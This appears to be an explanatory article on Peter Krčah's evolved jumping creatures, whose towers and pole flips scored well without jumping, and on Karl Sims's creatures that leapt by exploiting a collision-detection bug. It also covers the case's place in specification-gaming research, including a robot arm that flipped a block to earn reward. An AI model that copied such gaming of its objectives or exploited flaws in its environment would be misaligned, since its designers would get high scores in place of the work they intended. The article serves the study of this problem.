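# Peter Krčah's evolved jumping creatures (2008) and the collision-detection bug attributed to them

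## What was Peter Krčah trying to evolve, and how did the system work?

In work published in 2008, Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, bred simulated creatures for their ability to jump. Some earned high scores without jumping, because they were tall or because they toppled head first and swung a foot into the air. Some retellings say instead that the creatures leapt by exploiting a bug in collision detection, the code that detects when simulated bodies touch. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, traces that bug to an older set of creatures, which Karl Sims evolved in 1994. Krčah and Sims are both co-authors of the collection.

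### Background

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly copies, varies and selects candidate designs by their scores. Copying and varying are simple steps. As Lehman and colleagues describe them, a program duplicates a data structure in memory (the candidate's genome) and randomly changes some of its elements. The researcher expresses the goal through the fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate and so determines which ones the program breeds from. Someone who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, breed from the controllers that got furthest, and repeat. The program selects controllers by their scores alone, without any concept of walking.

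A virtual creature is a simulated body of connected blocks, controlled by a small network. An evolutionary algorithm produces both the body and the network. The creature exists only inside a physics engine, software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide in small steps of time. At each step, the engine adds up the forces on every block, updates the blocks' speeds and positions, checks whether any blocks touch or overlap, and pushes overlapping ones apart. Because the engine computes motion in steps rather than continuously, a simulated body can sometimes do things that a physical robot of the same shape could not.

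Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what its author intended. In virtual creatures, one cause is a misspecified fitness function, as with Krčah's jumpers. Such a function rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted, so a creature can score well with ordinary movements or none. Another cause is an error in the simulated physics that lets a creature score highly by moving in ways that are impossible in the real world. This is called a simulator exploit, and Sims's creatures with the collision bug are an example.

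### Sims's creatures and Krčah's new implementation

Before Sims, researchers had mostly evolved controllers for bodies that people had designed. Sims evolved the bodies too, so that body and controller could adapt to each other.

The genome in Sims's system is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node describes a block: its dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. Each connection specifies where on the parent the new block sits, at what angle and at what scale. To build a creature, the program starts at a root node and follows the connections outward, adding a block at each one. If a connection leads back to a node the program has already visited, the program adds the same kind of block again, up to a limit stored in the node. A short genome can therefore describe a long segmented snake or a body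 with four identical flippers.

Each node contains a second, smaller graph that describes the neural circuitry for that block. When the program makes four flippers from one node, each flipper gets its own copy of the circuitry. Sensors in the blocks measure joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light source. The network combines these signals, and its outputs become forces at the joints.

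Sims selected creatures for swimming, walking, jumping and following a light. A population typically held 300 creatures, each tested for perhaps ten simulated seconds. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the remaining places. For jumping, a creature's score was the maximum height its lowest part reached above the ground.

Krčah rebuilt this system from scratch. His conference paper *Evolving virtual creatures revisited* (2007) presents a complete new implementation with all the properties of the original bodies and controllers. The paper describes this as the first milestone in a larger plan to apply thirteen years of newer results on neural networks and genetic algorithms to Sims's creatures and get them to solve harder tasks. (A genetic algorithm is a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, and the two terms are interchangeable here.) Sims had used his own code to simulate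 the physics, whereas Krčah used the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), a ready-made software library. This difference matters for the attribution of the collision bug because an error in Sims's code would not carry over to a different engine.

The new creatures swam and walked in various ways. A blogger who met Krčah at a poster session in July 2008 wrote in *Evolution of Robotical Organisms* (2008) that their motion evoked biological movement, but that their bodies were "still very blocky and artificial".

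### Hierarchical NEAT

The next step was a better search algorithm. Krčah described it most fully in the slides for a talk on September 23, 2008, *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008), which had the same title as the conference paper. According to the slides, the ultimate goal was to design both the hardware and the software of robots automatically. But a single run of evolution typically took hours or days, because every candidate needed its own simulated test and simulation ran only about ten times faster than reality. Buying more computers was one way to save time, but Krčah worked on finding an algorithm that needed fewer tests.

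He attributed much of the waste to mating. Combining two parents is useful if the child gets, say, a good leg from one and a good torso from the other, but the program must work out which parts of the parents correspond. Sims's system made no real attempt at this. In crossover, one of its two mating methods, the program lined up the parents' nodes in whatever order the computer stored them, copied nodes from the first parent, and switched to the second parent at some point along the row. If a copied connection pointed to a node that didn't exist, the program reassigned it at random. In grafting, the other method, the program cut a connection in one parent and attached it to a randomly chosen node of the other. With either method, a leg could easily end up where a torso should be.

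Krčah took his remedy from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm for evolving neural networks that Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2002. NEAT gives every new structural element a unique number, called a historical marking, which offspring inherit along with the element. Elements with the same number in different individuals descend from the same original, so the program can match them without analyzing what they do.

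Krčah's version, Hierarchical NEAT (hNEAT), applies the markings at two levels, to the nodes and connections of the body graph and to the neurons and neural connections inside each body part. To mate two creatures, the program first aligns their body nodes by marking, then aligns the neurons within each pair of nodes in the same way. It then performs an ordinary crossover, mixing corresponding parts from the two parents.

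For example, suppose an ancestor has a torso marked 1 and a leg marked 2. One line of descendants gains a tail, marked 3, and another gains an arm, marked 4. When a tailed creature mates with an armed one, the program pairs torso with torso and leg with leg, even if their sizes have changed, and leaves the tail and the arm unpaired.

The same alignment yields a measure of how alike two creatures are. Krčah calls it a similarity measure, though it runs from 0 for identical creatures to 1 for completely different ones, so it is really a distance:

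$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

$n$ is the number of distinct marked nodes and connections across the two creatures. For a matched pair of nodes, $d_i$ is itself an average over the neurons and neural connections inside them. For an element with no counterpart, $d_i = 1$. If the torsos and legs in the example are still identical, the distance, ignoring connections, is $(0+0+1+1)/4 = 0.5$.

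The program uses this distance to sort the population into species, and members of a species share their fitness. In NEAT this means dividing each creature's score by the number of creatures in its species, so that a species doesn't get more offspring just because it is large. This is meant to protect new designs. A creature that has just gained a limb will usually do worse than its relatives at first, because its network has not yet adapted to the limb, and under plain selection it would probably die out before its descendants could improve. Without this protection, a population tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist.

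The last idea taken from NEAT is to start evolution with very simple bodies and add structure gradually. Krčah had developed the whole scheme in *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), which he first wrote as a master's thesis in 2007 and which the university recognised for a further degree in 2013. Each body part of a creature has its own small network, and one extra network provides central coordination. In side experiments described in the thesis, creatures could evolve to follow a light without the central network, and the choice of functions available to the neurons made no significant difference.

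### The 2008 experiments

Krčah tested the algorithm on four fitness functions: walking, jumping, swimming and light-following. For each one he set a winning score in advance and measured performance by the number of fitness evaluations (simulated tests of one creature) needed before a creature reached it. Each configuration of the algorithm got 30 runs of 100 generations. A run counted as a failure if no creature reached the winning score within 30,000 evaluations. That limit equals 300 creatures per generation, the same as Sims's usual population.

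The main comparison was with a standard genetic algorithm using Sims's grafting and crossover. Hierarchical NEAT did consistently better on the four tasks, and Krčah's summary is that it evolved robots of a given fitness twice as fast. He also ran ablations, in which one removes a component of an algorithm to see how much worse it gets, and varied the starting population. The slides give these figures without naming the task behind them:

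| Configuration | Mean evaluations to a winner | Standard deviation | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm, random three-node starting bodies | 16,705 | 6,340 | 8% |
| Without mating | 22,441 | 6,146 | 20% |
| Without speciation | 20,456 | 6,314 | 20% |
| Random two-node starting bodies | 11,504 | 5,871 | 3% |
| Random four-node starting bodies | 29,921 | 387 | 93% |
| Uniform two-node starting bodies | 16,811 | 8,191 | 21% |

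Removing mating raised the average number of evaluations by about a third, and removing speciation raised it by a bit more than a fifth. Krčah reports checking the differences for statistical significance (p < 0.02). If anything, the averages understate the benefit of the two components, because failed runs must have been counted at the limit of 30,000 evaluations. The average for four-node bodies was 29,921 with a standard deviation of 387, and the few successful runs, all at or below 30,000, could not have produced that large a deviation alone. A failed run might have needed 40,000 evaluations or never finished, and the configurations without mating or speciation failed more than twice as often as the full algorithm.

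The starting bodies mattered just as much, though. Going from three nodes to two saved about 5,200 evaluations on average, which is nearly as much as mating contributed and more than speciation did. Going from three to four nearly always led to failure. This fits NEAT's principle of starting small, but it also means that a fair part of the algorithm's speed depended on a setting that has nothing to do with historical markings. (The failure rates have a small oddity too. No whole number of runs out of 30 gives 8% or 21%, so the number of runs behind each row probably varied a little.)

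One run took 70 minutes on seven computers, or about eight hours of processor time. All the experiments together took eight months of processor time, which Krčah completed in less than four days by using 70 computers. That comes to roughly 700 runs, each testing up to 30,000 creatures. Nobody can watch that many creatures move, so an experimenter in this position looks at scores first, and then at the behaviour of a few individuals that seem interesting.

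All of this was research on search efficiency. The slides present no case of a creature cheating. They list future work as further analysis of the creatures' complexity, building evolved robots in reality, and computing on clusters of more than 1,000 machines. Krčah studied similar questions in his doctoral dissertation, *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots* (2016), where he let robots modify their bodies through learning during their lifetimes. This reduced the computation needed to reach a target fitness. He also showed that novelty search, which ignores the original objective and looks for any new behaviour, can avoid getting stuck at a local optimum on certain problems.

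A run in the 2008 experiments succeeded as soon as any creature reached the winning score, so a creature that reached it without jumping counted as much as one that jumped. How easily a creature could do that depends on the formula for the jumping score. The slides list jumping among the four fitness functions but give no formula for it. Lehman and colleagues, who cite the 2008 conference paper for the case, describe two sets of jumping experiments. The first used the height of the creature's centre of gravity as the score, and the second used the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. Lehman and colleagues don't say which of the two, if either, produced the efficiency results.

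## What did the creatures do when they were selected for jumping?

Krčah wanted creatures to jump as high above the ground as possible, but both scores that Lehman and colleagues describe had loopholes.

### The first score and the tower

In the first set of experiments, a creature's score was the greatest height that its centre of gravity (the average position of its mass) reached during the test. For a body of $N$ blocks:

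$$F_1 = \max_{0 \le t \le T} c(t), \qquad c(t) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, z_i(t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

$t$ is the time since the start of the test and $T$ is the test's length. $m_i$ is the mass of block $i$, and $z_i(t)$ is the height of that block's centre above the ground. $c(t)$ is the height of the creature's centre of gravity.

Selection for jumping mostly produced creatures around 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a creature shaped like a tall tower, which got a high score without moving.

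Splitting the score in two makes the loophole easier to see:

$$F_1 = c(0) + \left(\max_{0 \le t \le T} c(t) - c(0)\right)$$

The first term is the height of the centre of gravity before the creature moves, and the part in brackets is how far it then rises. Only the rise measures jumping. Suppose a 15 cm creature has its mass spread evenly, so that its centre of gravity starts at 7.5 cm. A 7 cm jump brings it to 14.5 cm. A motionless column 29 cm tall gets the same score, and each extra centimetre of height adds half a centimetre to the score. If scoring starts at the first instant of the test, the column doesn't need to be stable, because it gets its full score before it can fall.

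Towers turned up only occasionally, which is a bit surprising given how simple the strategy is. Lehman and colleagues don't explain why. The reason may be a local optimum. In a population of small jumpers, a slightly longer body might spoil the jump without adding enough height to make up for the loss.

### The second score and the pole flip

The next set of experiments was an attempt to close this loophole. The score was now the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out closest to it. Write $b_i(t)$ for the height of the lowest point of block $i$ at time $t$, and $k$ for the block that is lowest when the test begins:

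$$F_2 = \max_{0 \le t \le T} b_k(t), \qquad k = \arg\min_{i}\, b_i(0)$$

Here $\arg\min$ is the block for which the quantity is smallest. A static tower now scores zero because its bottom block never leaves the ground.

Krčah first looked at the numerical output, which showed that some of the creatures were extremely tall and that their jumps scored nearly ten times better than before. Lehman and colleagues don't give the baseline, but if it was the earlier 7 cm jump, the new scores were a little under 70 cm. High scores for such tall creatures were already suspicious, because the new score was supposed to give them no advantage for their height.

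Each creature had a few large blocks at the top, forming a head-like mass, on a long thin vertical pole. At the start of the test, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first while the foot swung up into the air. The test counted only the gap between the ground and the block that had started lowest. That block was the foot, so the flip made the gap large.

The flaw is that the program picks block $k$ once, at the start, and then tracks it regardless of what the rest of the body does. This is harmless for an ordinary jump because the feet are the lowest part of the body before takeoff and usually stay lowest in the air, so their height is the height of the jump. In a pole flip, the head becomes the lowest part, but the formula doesn't include its height. The flaw is much easier to see once somebody has described the flip, and Lehman and colleagues warn about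 this kind of hindsight.

### Three scores compared

A small change to the formula deals with the choice of block. The following score is an illustration, and nothing suggests that Krčah used it as a fix:

$$F_3 = \max_{0 \le t \le T}\; \min_{i}\; b_i(t)$$

At each moment, the program finds the lowest point of the whole body, which can be on any block. The score $F_3$ is the greatest height this point reaches. It can never exceed $F_2$, because the lowest point of the body is never higher than the lowest point of block $k$. A creature also gets no credit while any part of it is touching the ground.

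The two formulas are hard to tell apart when described in ordinary English. Sims's jumping score, for example, is the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. That is $F_3$ if "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, and $F_2$ if it means the part that was lowest at the start.

The table below applies all three scores to example creatures. The jumper has the height and jump that Lehman and colleagues report, and the other dimensions and masses are invented. The tower is a uniform column. The flipping creature weighs 1 kg and has a 10 cm cube for a head (900 g), a 58 cm pole (90 g) and a foot 2 cm thick (10 g).

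| Creature | $F_1$: centre of gravity | $F_2$: block that started lowest | $F_3$: lowest point at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Static tower, 70 cm tall | 35 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole flip, 70 cm tall, always touching the ground | 61 cm | 68 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole flip, 70 cm tall, turning over in mid-air | 61 cm | 68 cm | about 44 cm |

Under $F_1$, the creature that actually jumps scores lowest. The flipping creature scores even higher than the tower, because its mass is concentrated near the top and its centre of gravity starts at 61 cm. Under $F_2$, the tower scores zero, but the flipping creature scores 68 cm, which is the height of the underside of its foot once it is upside down and 9.7 times the height of the real jump.

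The flip's score under $F_3$ depends on how the creature performs it. In the third row, the creature tips over until its head rests on the ground, then swings the pole up. Some block is touching the ground at every moment, so the flip scores zero and the creature that actually jumps scores higher.

The last row is probably closer to what Krčah's creatures did, since they kicked off before they fell. If the kick is hard enough for the creature to turn over completely on the way down, at one instant the pole is roughly horizontal and the entire body is about 44 cm up. $F_3$ counts this as a 44 cm jump. In a sense it is one, but the creature got there by starting tall and pulling its foot up. So $F_3$ fixes the choice of block but doesn't fully remove the advantage of starting tall.

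### Where the energy comes from

A foot can rise to ten times the height of a normal jump even when the simulated physics works correctly, as some calculations for the invented creature show.

Lifting a mass $m$ by a height $h$ takes energy $mgh$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², and lowering it releases the same amount. Between standing on its foot and standing on its head, the creature's three parts change height as follows:

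- The centre of the head drops from 65 cm to 5 cm, which releases $0.9 \times 9.81 \times 0.60 \approx 5.30$ joules.
- The centre of the pole rises from 31 cm to 39 cm, which takes about 0.07 joules.
- The foot rises by 68 cm, which also takes about 0.07 joules, because it weighs only 10 grams.

The creature therefore ends with about 5.2 joules less potential energy than it started with, because its heavy head has fallen while its light foot has risen. $F_2$ depends only on the foot.

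Turning over in mid-air also takes energy. The centre of gravity falls about 53 cm in roughly a third of a second, and a half-turn in that time requires about 0.8 joules of rotational energy. Gravity can't start a body spinning in free fall, so the spin has to come from the kick or from the first part of the topple, while the foot is still pushing against the ground. Both are legitimate sources, and a creature that jumps without exploiting a bug also gets its energy from forces at its joints.

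The same 0.8 joules would lift this 1 kg creature about 8 cm in a straight jump, which would score 8 cm under $F_2$ compared with 68 cm for the flip. Jumping high enough to raise its foot to 68 cm would take about 6.7 joules. Any search method that compares creatures by $F_2$ will therefore favour the flip once it finds one.

This shows that the pole flip doesn't require errors in the physics engine, and that someone could build a toy of the same shape that flips over on a real table. Lehman and colleagues accordingly list the tower and the flip under misspecified fitness functions, separately from software bugs. The engine may still have made errors in Krčah's runs.

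### Sims's falling towers

Sims had seen creatures use the same stored energy fourteen years earlier, when he selected for speed over land. A creature's score was its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over, rather than by the clever limbs or snakelike motions Sims had hoped for. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

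The incentive is similar to the one behind Krčah's towers. A rigid tower that topples around its foot and lands flat moves its centre of gravity sideways by about half its height. If it then lies still, doubling its height doubles its average velocity over the ten seconds. Height also helped in a contest Sims set up, in which pairs of creatures competed to control a cube lying between them. Some creatures evolved to be tall enough to fall on the cube before their opponents could reach it. Sims responded by making taller creatures start further back.

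For walking, Sims used a different remedy, letting each creature settle before scoring began. The program first ran the simulation without friction or forces from the joints until the creature's centre of gravity reached a stable minimum height. A tall, unstable creature fell over during this period, so the fall did not add to its score.

A settling period would probably have helped Krčah too, but it would not have been enough by itself. A heavy head on a thin pole would normally topple during it, so the creature would start the test lying down, without its 5 joules. But under $F_2$, a creature that is lying down can still raise whichever block counts as the lowest while resting on the others, as a person lying on the floor can lift a leg. Under $F_1$, a tower with a broad base would stay upright and keep its full score.

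Combining settling with $F_3$ would make cheating considerably harder, because most creatures would have little height left to exploit and would have to get every block off the ground at once. A tall creature on a broad base could still pull up its legs and drop. Subtracting the settled height of the centre of gravity from $F_1$ would prevent that, but it would reward a creature that settles into a crouch and merely stands up.

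### When the story reached print

Lehman and colleagues end their account of the jumpers with the pole flip. They don't say how Krčah scored jumping afterwards or whether he ran a third set of experiments. They also don't give the number of runs. Their only indication of how common the towers were is the word "occasionally", and they give no indication for the flips.

The abstracts of the 2008 conference paper and *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* don't mention cheating, and neither do Krčah's slides. The earliest account of the cheating that can be identified with confidence is in the 2018 preprint of the anecdote collection, about ten years after the experiments.

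That delay is a reason to treat the figures (15 cm, 7 cm, "nearly tenfold") as approximate. The behaviour is better supported, because Krčah co-wrote the collection and the published version includes pictures of the flip and a link to a video of it.

If the 2008 efficiency tests used $F_1$ or $F_2$ as the jumping score, the comparison between Hierarchical NEAT and the standard genetic algorithm would still be fair, because both algorithms searched for high values of the same formula. But the jumping results might partly measure how quickly each algorithm found a tower or a flip.

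## Whose creatures used a collision-detection bug to leap?

The creatures were Karl Sims's. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims was selecting for jumping when some creatures evolved to knock corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. This triggered an error in the collision detection and response code, which threw the creatures into the air like "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". Both the 2018 preprint and the 2020 journal version attribute the creatures to Sims and describe the same behavior.

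Krčah's jumpers appear elsewhere in the same article with a different explanation. Their towers and pole flips scored well because of how he measured a jump. Both men were co-authors and could have objected if the article had swapped their creatures.

Sims's jumping score gave a creature thrown into the air credit for the whole flight, but the jumpers he reported in 1994 were simple and less varied than his swimmers and walkers.

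### How a collision can create energy

When two real objects collide, their surfaces push back as soon as they touch. Squeezing them together takes energy, and they give back at most that much when they spring apart. A physics engine computes motion in steps, so two blocks can be slightly apart at one step and deep inside each other at the next, without any force having resisted the overlap.

The engine then has to separate the overlapping blocks. One common technique, the penalty method, treats the overlap as a compressed spring and pushes the blocks apart harder the deeper they overlap. The blocks gain the spring's energy without having done the work of compressing it.

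Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the contact spring has a stiffness $k$ of 10,000 newtons per metre and the overlap $x$ is 2 cm:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 \times 0.02^2 = 2 \text{ joules}$$

That is enough to lift a 0.2 kg block by about 1 m. Yet the block needs very little energy to get into this position. If the engine takes steps of a thirtieth of a second, a block moving at 0.6 m/s travels 2 cm in one step with only 0.036 joules of kinetic energy. In a real collision, that energy would compress the same spring by less than 3 mm. In the simulation, the block can go in with 0.036 joules and come out with 2, about 56 times as much.

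In this worst case, where one step ends just before contact and the next ends with the full overlap, the ratio of the spring's energy to the block's kinetic energy is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}k(v\,\Delta t)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2} = \frac{k\,\Delta t^2}{m}$$

where $v$ is the block's speed, $m$ its mass and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. The speed cancels out. The ratio rises with the square of the step length, so halving the step cuts it to a quarter. For the block in the example, it falls to 1 at a step of about 4.5 milliseconds.

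Extra energy alone isn't enough for a leap. If two parts of a floating body push each other apart with equal and opposite forces, they fly in opposite directions and the body's centre of gravity stays on its old course. To rise, the creature has to push against something outside itself. For instance, the spring might drive the lower part into the ground, which would then push back. Or the engine's error might make the two forces unequal, which would violate conservation of momentum and let a creature lift itself just by hitting itself. Lehman and colleagues don't say which of these happened, or exactly what the error was.

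The simulator that Sims described in 1994 had several safeguards against deep overlaps. If a step produced a new overlap beyond a set tolerance, the program went back and took a shorter step. It also briefly simulated each new body to push apart any blocks that overlapped from the start, and it discarded creatures whose blocks still overlapped afterward. Without this check, a creature could have started its test with energy stored in its overlapping blocks, as in a compressed spring.

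Sims used instantaneous impulses at high speeds and penalty springs at low speeds to push colliding blocks apart. Taylor and Massey simply call Sims's method the penalty method in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, a 2001 account of rebuilding his system with commercial physics software.

So the 2 cm overlap in the illustration probably would not have lasted in the simulator Sims described. Corners may have been an exception. When a corner sinks into a flat face, there is one obvious direction to push it out, but there isn't when two corners overlap, and a program that picks a bad direction or misjudges the depth can apply a very large force. Sims may also have repaired the collision code before he described it, and his swimmers give some reason to think he had.

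### Twitching swimmers and shrinking robots

When Sims selected for swimming, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's method of numerical integration, the calculation that turns forces into motion from one step to the next. The simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant throughout each step. This worked well for typical motion, but when parts moved fast, the errors could add up to free energy.

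The effect of speed is easy to see in a simple case. Take a weight swinging back and forth on a frictionless spring $f$ times per second. Its energy should stay constant, but each step of Euler's method multiplies it by

$$1 + (2\pi f\,\Delta t)^2$$

With steps of one millisecond, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy each second. A weight that swings ten times per second ends each second with about 50 times the energy it had at the start. (A twitching limb isn't an ideal spring, and water would slow it down, but the same kind of error is at work.)

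Sims's rule for muscles may help explain why the twitching parts were small. He set a joint's maximum strength by the larger cross-section of the two blocks it connected, so a small block on a large body could have a joint that was very powerful for the block's weight. Unlike a jumper in mid-air, a swimmer always has water to push against, so it needed only free energy.

Lehman and colleagues say little about the repairs to Sims's simulator. They report that after the patches, creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. By 1994, the simulator Sims described had replaced Euler's method with a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which evaluates the forces several times within a step, estimates the remaining error and adjusts the step length. This change was probably the patch for the swimmers. If so, the simulator in the published description had already been repaired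 at least once, and its careful handling of contacts may be the result of another repair.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later encountered a bug more similar to the collision bug while evolving soft robots, whose bodies consist of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable.

Robots then evolved with only a few cells, which made the time steps long. Their bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the engine pushed them back up with a strong corrective force. The robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor. The programmer normally controls $\Delta t$ in the collision formula above, but here it depended on the robot's body, so selection for speed could also favour bodies that made the physics less accurate.

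Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce sinking, and increased the damping on contact with the ground, which takes energy out of each bounce. The size limit excludes the bodies that had exploited the rule, while the other two changes address the contact itself.

In a 1994 passage quoted by the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, Sims warned that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors. He added that this could be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics simulation, though not necessarily the most practical.

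### Checking the attribution

Lehman and colleagues published their collection 24 years after Sims's experiments, a long time for a story to pass by word of mouth. Hayles gave an older account in 1999, writing that some of Sims's creatures had developed paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. According to her, they exploited a bug in how the simulated world defined conservation of momentum.

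Hayles doesn't mention jumping or corners, so she may be describing a different bug, or the same one more loosely. A momentum error would at least explain how a creature could move by hitting itself. A story linking Sims to creatures that moved this way was in print nine years before Krčah's 2008 paper, so it can't have started with Krčah's jumpers.

There is no comparable account for Krčah. His 2008 slides don't mention errors in the physics, and neither do the abstracts of the 2008 paper, of *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* and of his 2016 dissertation. *Solving deceptive tasks in robot body-brain co-evolution by searching for behavioral novelty* (Krčah, 2010) deals with searches that get stuck at a local optimum, which is a problem even in a perfect simulator.

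The bug's absence from the slides and abstracts is only weak evidence, however, because they also omit the towers and the pole flips, which Krčah certainly saw. Abstracts usually leave out things that went wrong along the way. The main evidence for the correction is that Lehman and colleagues and Hayles report a self-collision bug in Sims's simulator, and that Lehman and colleagues give a separate explanation for Krčah's high scores.

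Krčah's creatures could plausibly have exploited a bug too. He wouldn't have inherited Sims's error, but a ready-made engine like his can have errors of its own. Taylor and Massey found that creatures sometimes moved with forces too great for their commercial engine to resolve. Numerical errors then built up until the body "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. After working with several engines, they concluded that all of them had weaknesses in some situations and that an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into them.

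That makes a bug in Krčah's runs possible, but nobody who was there has reported one. A bug is also not needed to explain the high scores, since the pole flip works with ordinary physics.

It is less certain how the two cases came to be mixed up, but popular retellings that leave out the names may be one source. In 2018, Janelle Shane retold many of the anecdotes on her blog, AI Weirdness. Under the heading "Why jump when you can can-can?", she describes robots that were supposed to jump but grew tall and flung a leg into the air. A few paragraphs later, under "Clap to fly", she describes jumping robots that shoot upward whenever they crash two of their own body parts together. The first robots are Krčah's and the second are Sims's, but Shane names neither man.

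Shane distinguishes the two, introducing the clapping robots as belonging to "another simulation", but she changes some details. She says the original jumping score was the height of the tallest block, whereas Lehman and colleagues say it was the height of the centre of gravity. She describes the pole flip as a high kick. She also attributes the fast swimmers to rounding errors, which come from storing numbers with a limited number of digits, whereas Lehman and colleagues describe errors from computing motion in steps that were too coarse.

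The mistake may have come from a reader who remembered only "jumping robots" and "collision bug" and attached the wrong name, though this is a guess without evidence. In the collection, Krčah is the researcher who "bred creatures to jump", and the bug-driven leap takes up two sentences in a paragraph that begins with Sims's swimmers, so someone looking for the person behind the jumping creatures would find Krčah first.

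### Why the difference matters for a repair

Someone trying to evolve a real jump would need a different fix for each case. A better scoring formula can address the pole flip, but even one that tracks the lowest point of the whole body would give Sims's leapers full credit, because every part of their bodies was in the air in the simulation. A formula that uses only heights gives the same result whether the energy came from the creature's joints or from a bug.

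Fixing the physics, by contrast, would stop Sims's creatures from leaping, but a pole flip would score as well as before.

Taylor and Massey faced both kinds of problem in one project. Some of their creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass and earned them a score for distance without any continuous movement. The physics was correct, so fixing this required a different score. One alternative they tried was the distance covered by the body part that moved least.

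No such change would have helped with the exploding creatures. For those, Taylor and Massey counted the physics engine's warnings and stopped testing any creature that exceeded a limit. They also checked for extreme speeds and stopped testing creatures that had already blown apart.

Checks like these work best on violent failures. A creature that gained a little energy from each twitch, or a metre of height from one bad collision, might stay under the limits and breed. A smaller time step is a more general remedy, but it takes more computation. Taylor and Massey used steps of 0.05 seconds, and a typical run of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations already took four to eight hours on a single PC. Halving the step would have doubled the number of steps to compute for each creature.

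## How has the case been used in arguments about specification gaming?

Krčah's jumpers became known in AI safety through the anecdote collection, so their value as evidence depends partly on how its organisers gathered and selected the stories.

### How the collection came together

The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution, the field that runs evolution as a computer program. They received about 90 submissions and picked a "greatest hits" set, with 27 anecdotes in the first preprint (2018) and 32 in the journal article (2020). Everyone who contributed a chosen anecdote became a co-author, so Krčah and Sims are both listed as authors.

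Lehman and colleagues wanted first-hand accounts because the stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth, where details get garbled or lost. They partly blamed academic convention, because articles usually report only the final, successful experiments, and a creature that defeats its scoring formula is rarely the subject of the research. That may be why Krčah's story took about ten years to be published.

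The anecdotes fall into four rough groups. The first is misspecified fitness functions, which rewarded something other than what the experimenters intended. Lehman and colleagues called this group "selection gone wild" in the preprint. The second is unintended debugging, in which evolution exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware. The third group contains results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and the fourth contains results that resemble biology.

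Some cases are hard to classify as either a faulty score or faulty software. William Punch and physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms used the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. A gap in the simulated physics caused this, much as in Sims's case, but Lehman and colleagues classify it as a misspecified fitness function. Because the physics model was also the scoring formula, the gap was a fault in both the software and the score.

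One story in the biology group also came from Krčah's system. One of his swimmers had a small fin on its back with no obvious use. The fin was the remnant of a large block in the creature's early ancestors. Mutations in the program could not remove a body part, so once the block got in the way, evolution shrank it to the smallest allowed size and moved it to where it interfered least.

### Krakovna's list and DeepMind's article

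Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, began a public list of such cases in April 2018, the month after the preprint. The list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is a spreadsheet that gives a title, a short description and an original source for each case. The entry on Krčah's creatures is titled "Evolved creatures - pole vaulting". According to the description, the creatures "developed a long vertical pole and flipped over instead of jumping". The entry cites his 2008 conference paper and leaves out the towers.

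Krakovna correctly credits the collision bug to Sims in a separate entry, "Evolved creatures - clapping". Krakovna acknowledges Lehman and colleagues and Janelle Shane of AI Weirdness for both entries, so the list isn't independent evidence of what happened.

By 2020 the list had about 60 examples, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, used it to argue for more research on the problem. They don't discuss Krčah's creatures, but their main example has nearly the same flaw. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over. As in the pole flip, the reward depended on the height of one part chosen in advance, and turning the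 object upside down raised that part without the intended lift.

Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs as specification gaming alongside badly chosen rewards. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They see such cases as relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer assumed something false about the environment. The designer of a traffic-routing system, for example, could wrongly assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

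This works because they treat the training environment as part of the task specification. By that definition, Krčah's scoring formula and Sims's collision code were both faulty specifications. The broad definition is useful for asking whether a system will do what its designers intended. The narrower grouping by Lehman and colleagues is more useful for repairing the system, because it separates faults in the score from faults in the physics simulation.

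### The argument in steps

Put together, the two works support a general argument:

1. Designers usually can't score the goal itself, so they score something measurable that tends to go with it.
2. A search process selects on the score, and settles on whatever raises it most easily.
3. A change that blocks one loophole often leaves or opens another.
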